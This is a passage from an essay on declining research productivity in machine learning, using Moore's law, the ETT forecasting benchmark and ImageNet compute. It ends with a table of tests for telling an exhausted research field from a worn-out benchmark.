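Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a critique of the study, reports that they found research productivity in the economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

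The same calculation for ETT gives a much faster fall in productivity. The yearly gain shrank from 15% to 3.5% between 2022 and 2025. With a constant number of researchers, productivity would have fallen by a factor of about 4.5, or halved every 16 to 17 months. The true fall was probably steeper, because Wang et al. and Brigato et al. both describe exponentially growing interest in the field, though neither gives yearly counts. If the number of papers had doubled every year, the gain per paper would have fallen about 36-fold. But ETT may be close to its ceiling, in which case much of this decline reflects the limits of the benchmark rather than a slowdown in forecasting in general.

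Research productivity can be measured per unit of compute instead of per researcher. The vision transformer ViT-H/14 took about 8,500 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, and by then the ImageNet error was halving every 5.2 years instead of every 3.8. Productivity per unit of compute had therefore fallen more than 8,500-fold in nine years, though partly because compute had become much cheaper. Image recognition was still improving. Falling productivity means that progress takes more resources, and a field can keep improving exponentially for decades if its resources grow fast enough, as happened with computer chips.

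Rising effort can hide exhaustion for the same reason. Suppose productivity halves every two years while effort doubles every two years. Progress then looks perfectly steady. If effort stops growing, the pace halves every two years, and all future progress adds up to only

$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/2}\,dt = \frac{2}{\ln 2} \approx 2.9$$

years' worth at the old pace. Nothing in the record of scores would have given any warning.

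When researchers leave a field, it can look exhausted even though more progress is possible, as probably happened with Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Dividing gains by effort helps identify these cases, because both would fall together and gains per unit of effort would stay about the same. The ratio can't be calculated once nobody is working on the problem.

The main difficulty is deciding what to count. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that there are at least five ways to measure research productivity and that they don't move together. It also lists objections to Bloom's conclusion, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that machine learning researchers keep repeating each other's failed experiments because failures rarely get published. Doubling the number of researchers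 may then produce far fewer than twice as many new ideas, so productivity would fall even if good ideas were no harder to find.

### Exhausted field or worn-out benchmark

The four tests are most useful together, because an exhausted field and a worn-out benchmark should give different combinations of results.

| Test | Exhausted field | Worn-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The best systems are clearly below it | The best systems are at or near it |
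| Equal tuning | New methods do no better than old ones, even on hard tasks | New methods still win on harder tasks |
| Fresh data | Scores have also stopped rising on new tests with room to improve | Scores are still rising on such tests |
| Effort | Gains shrink although effort is steady or growing | Gains shrink on the old benchmark, but the same effort brings gains elsewhere |

ImageNet mostly fits the right-hand column. Its labels leave little room for meaningful gains, and networks kept improving on its hardest photographs after overall scores began to flatten.

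Metric learning in 2019 was closer to the left-hand column. New training rules were barely better than old ones, and the best still got almost a third of the bird searches wrong. But nobody had measured how many of those errors could be removed, and the gains reported in 2024 suggest that the field had stalled rather than run out of possible improvements.
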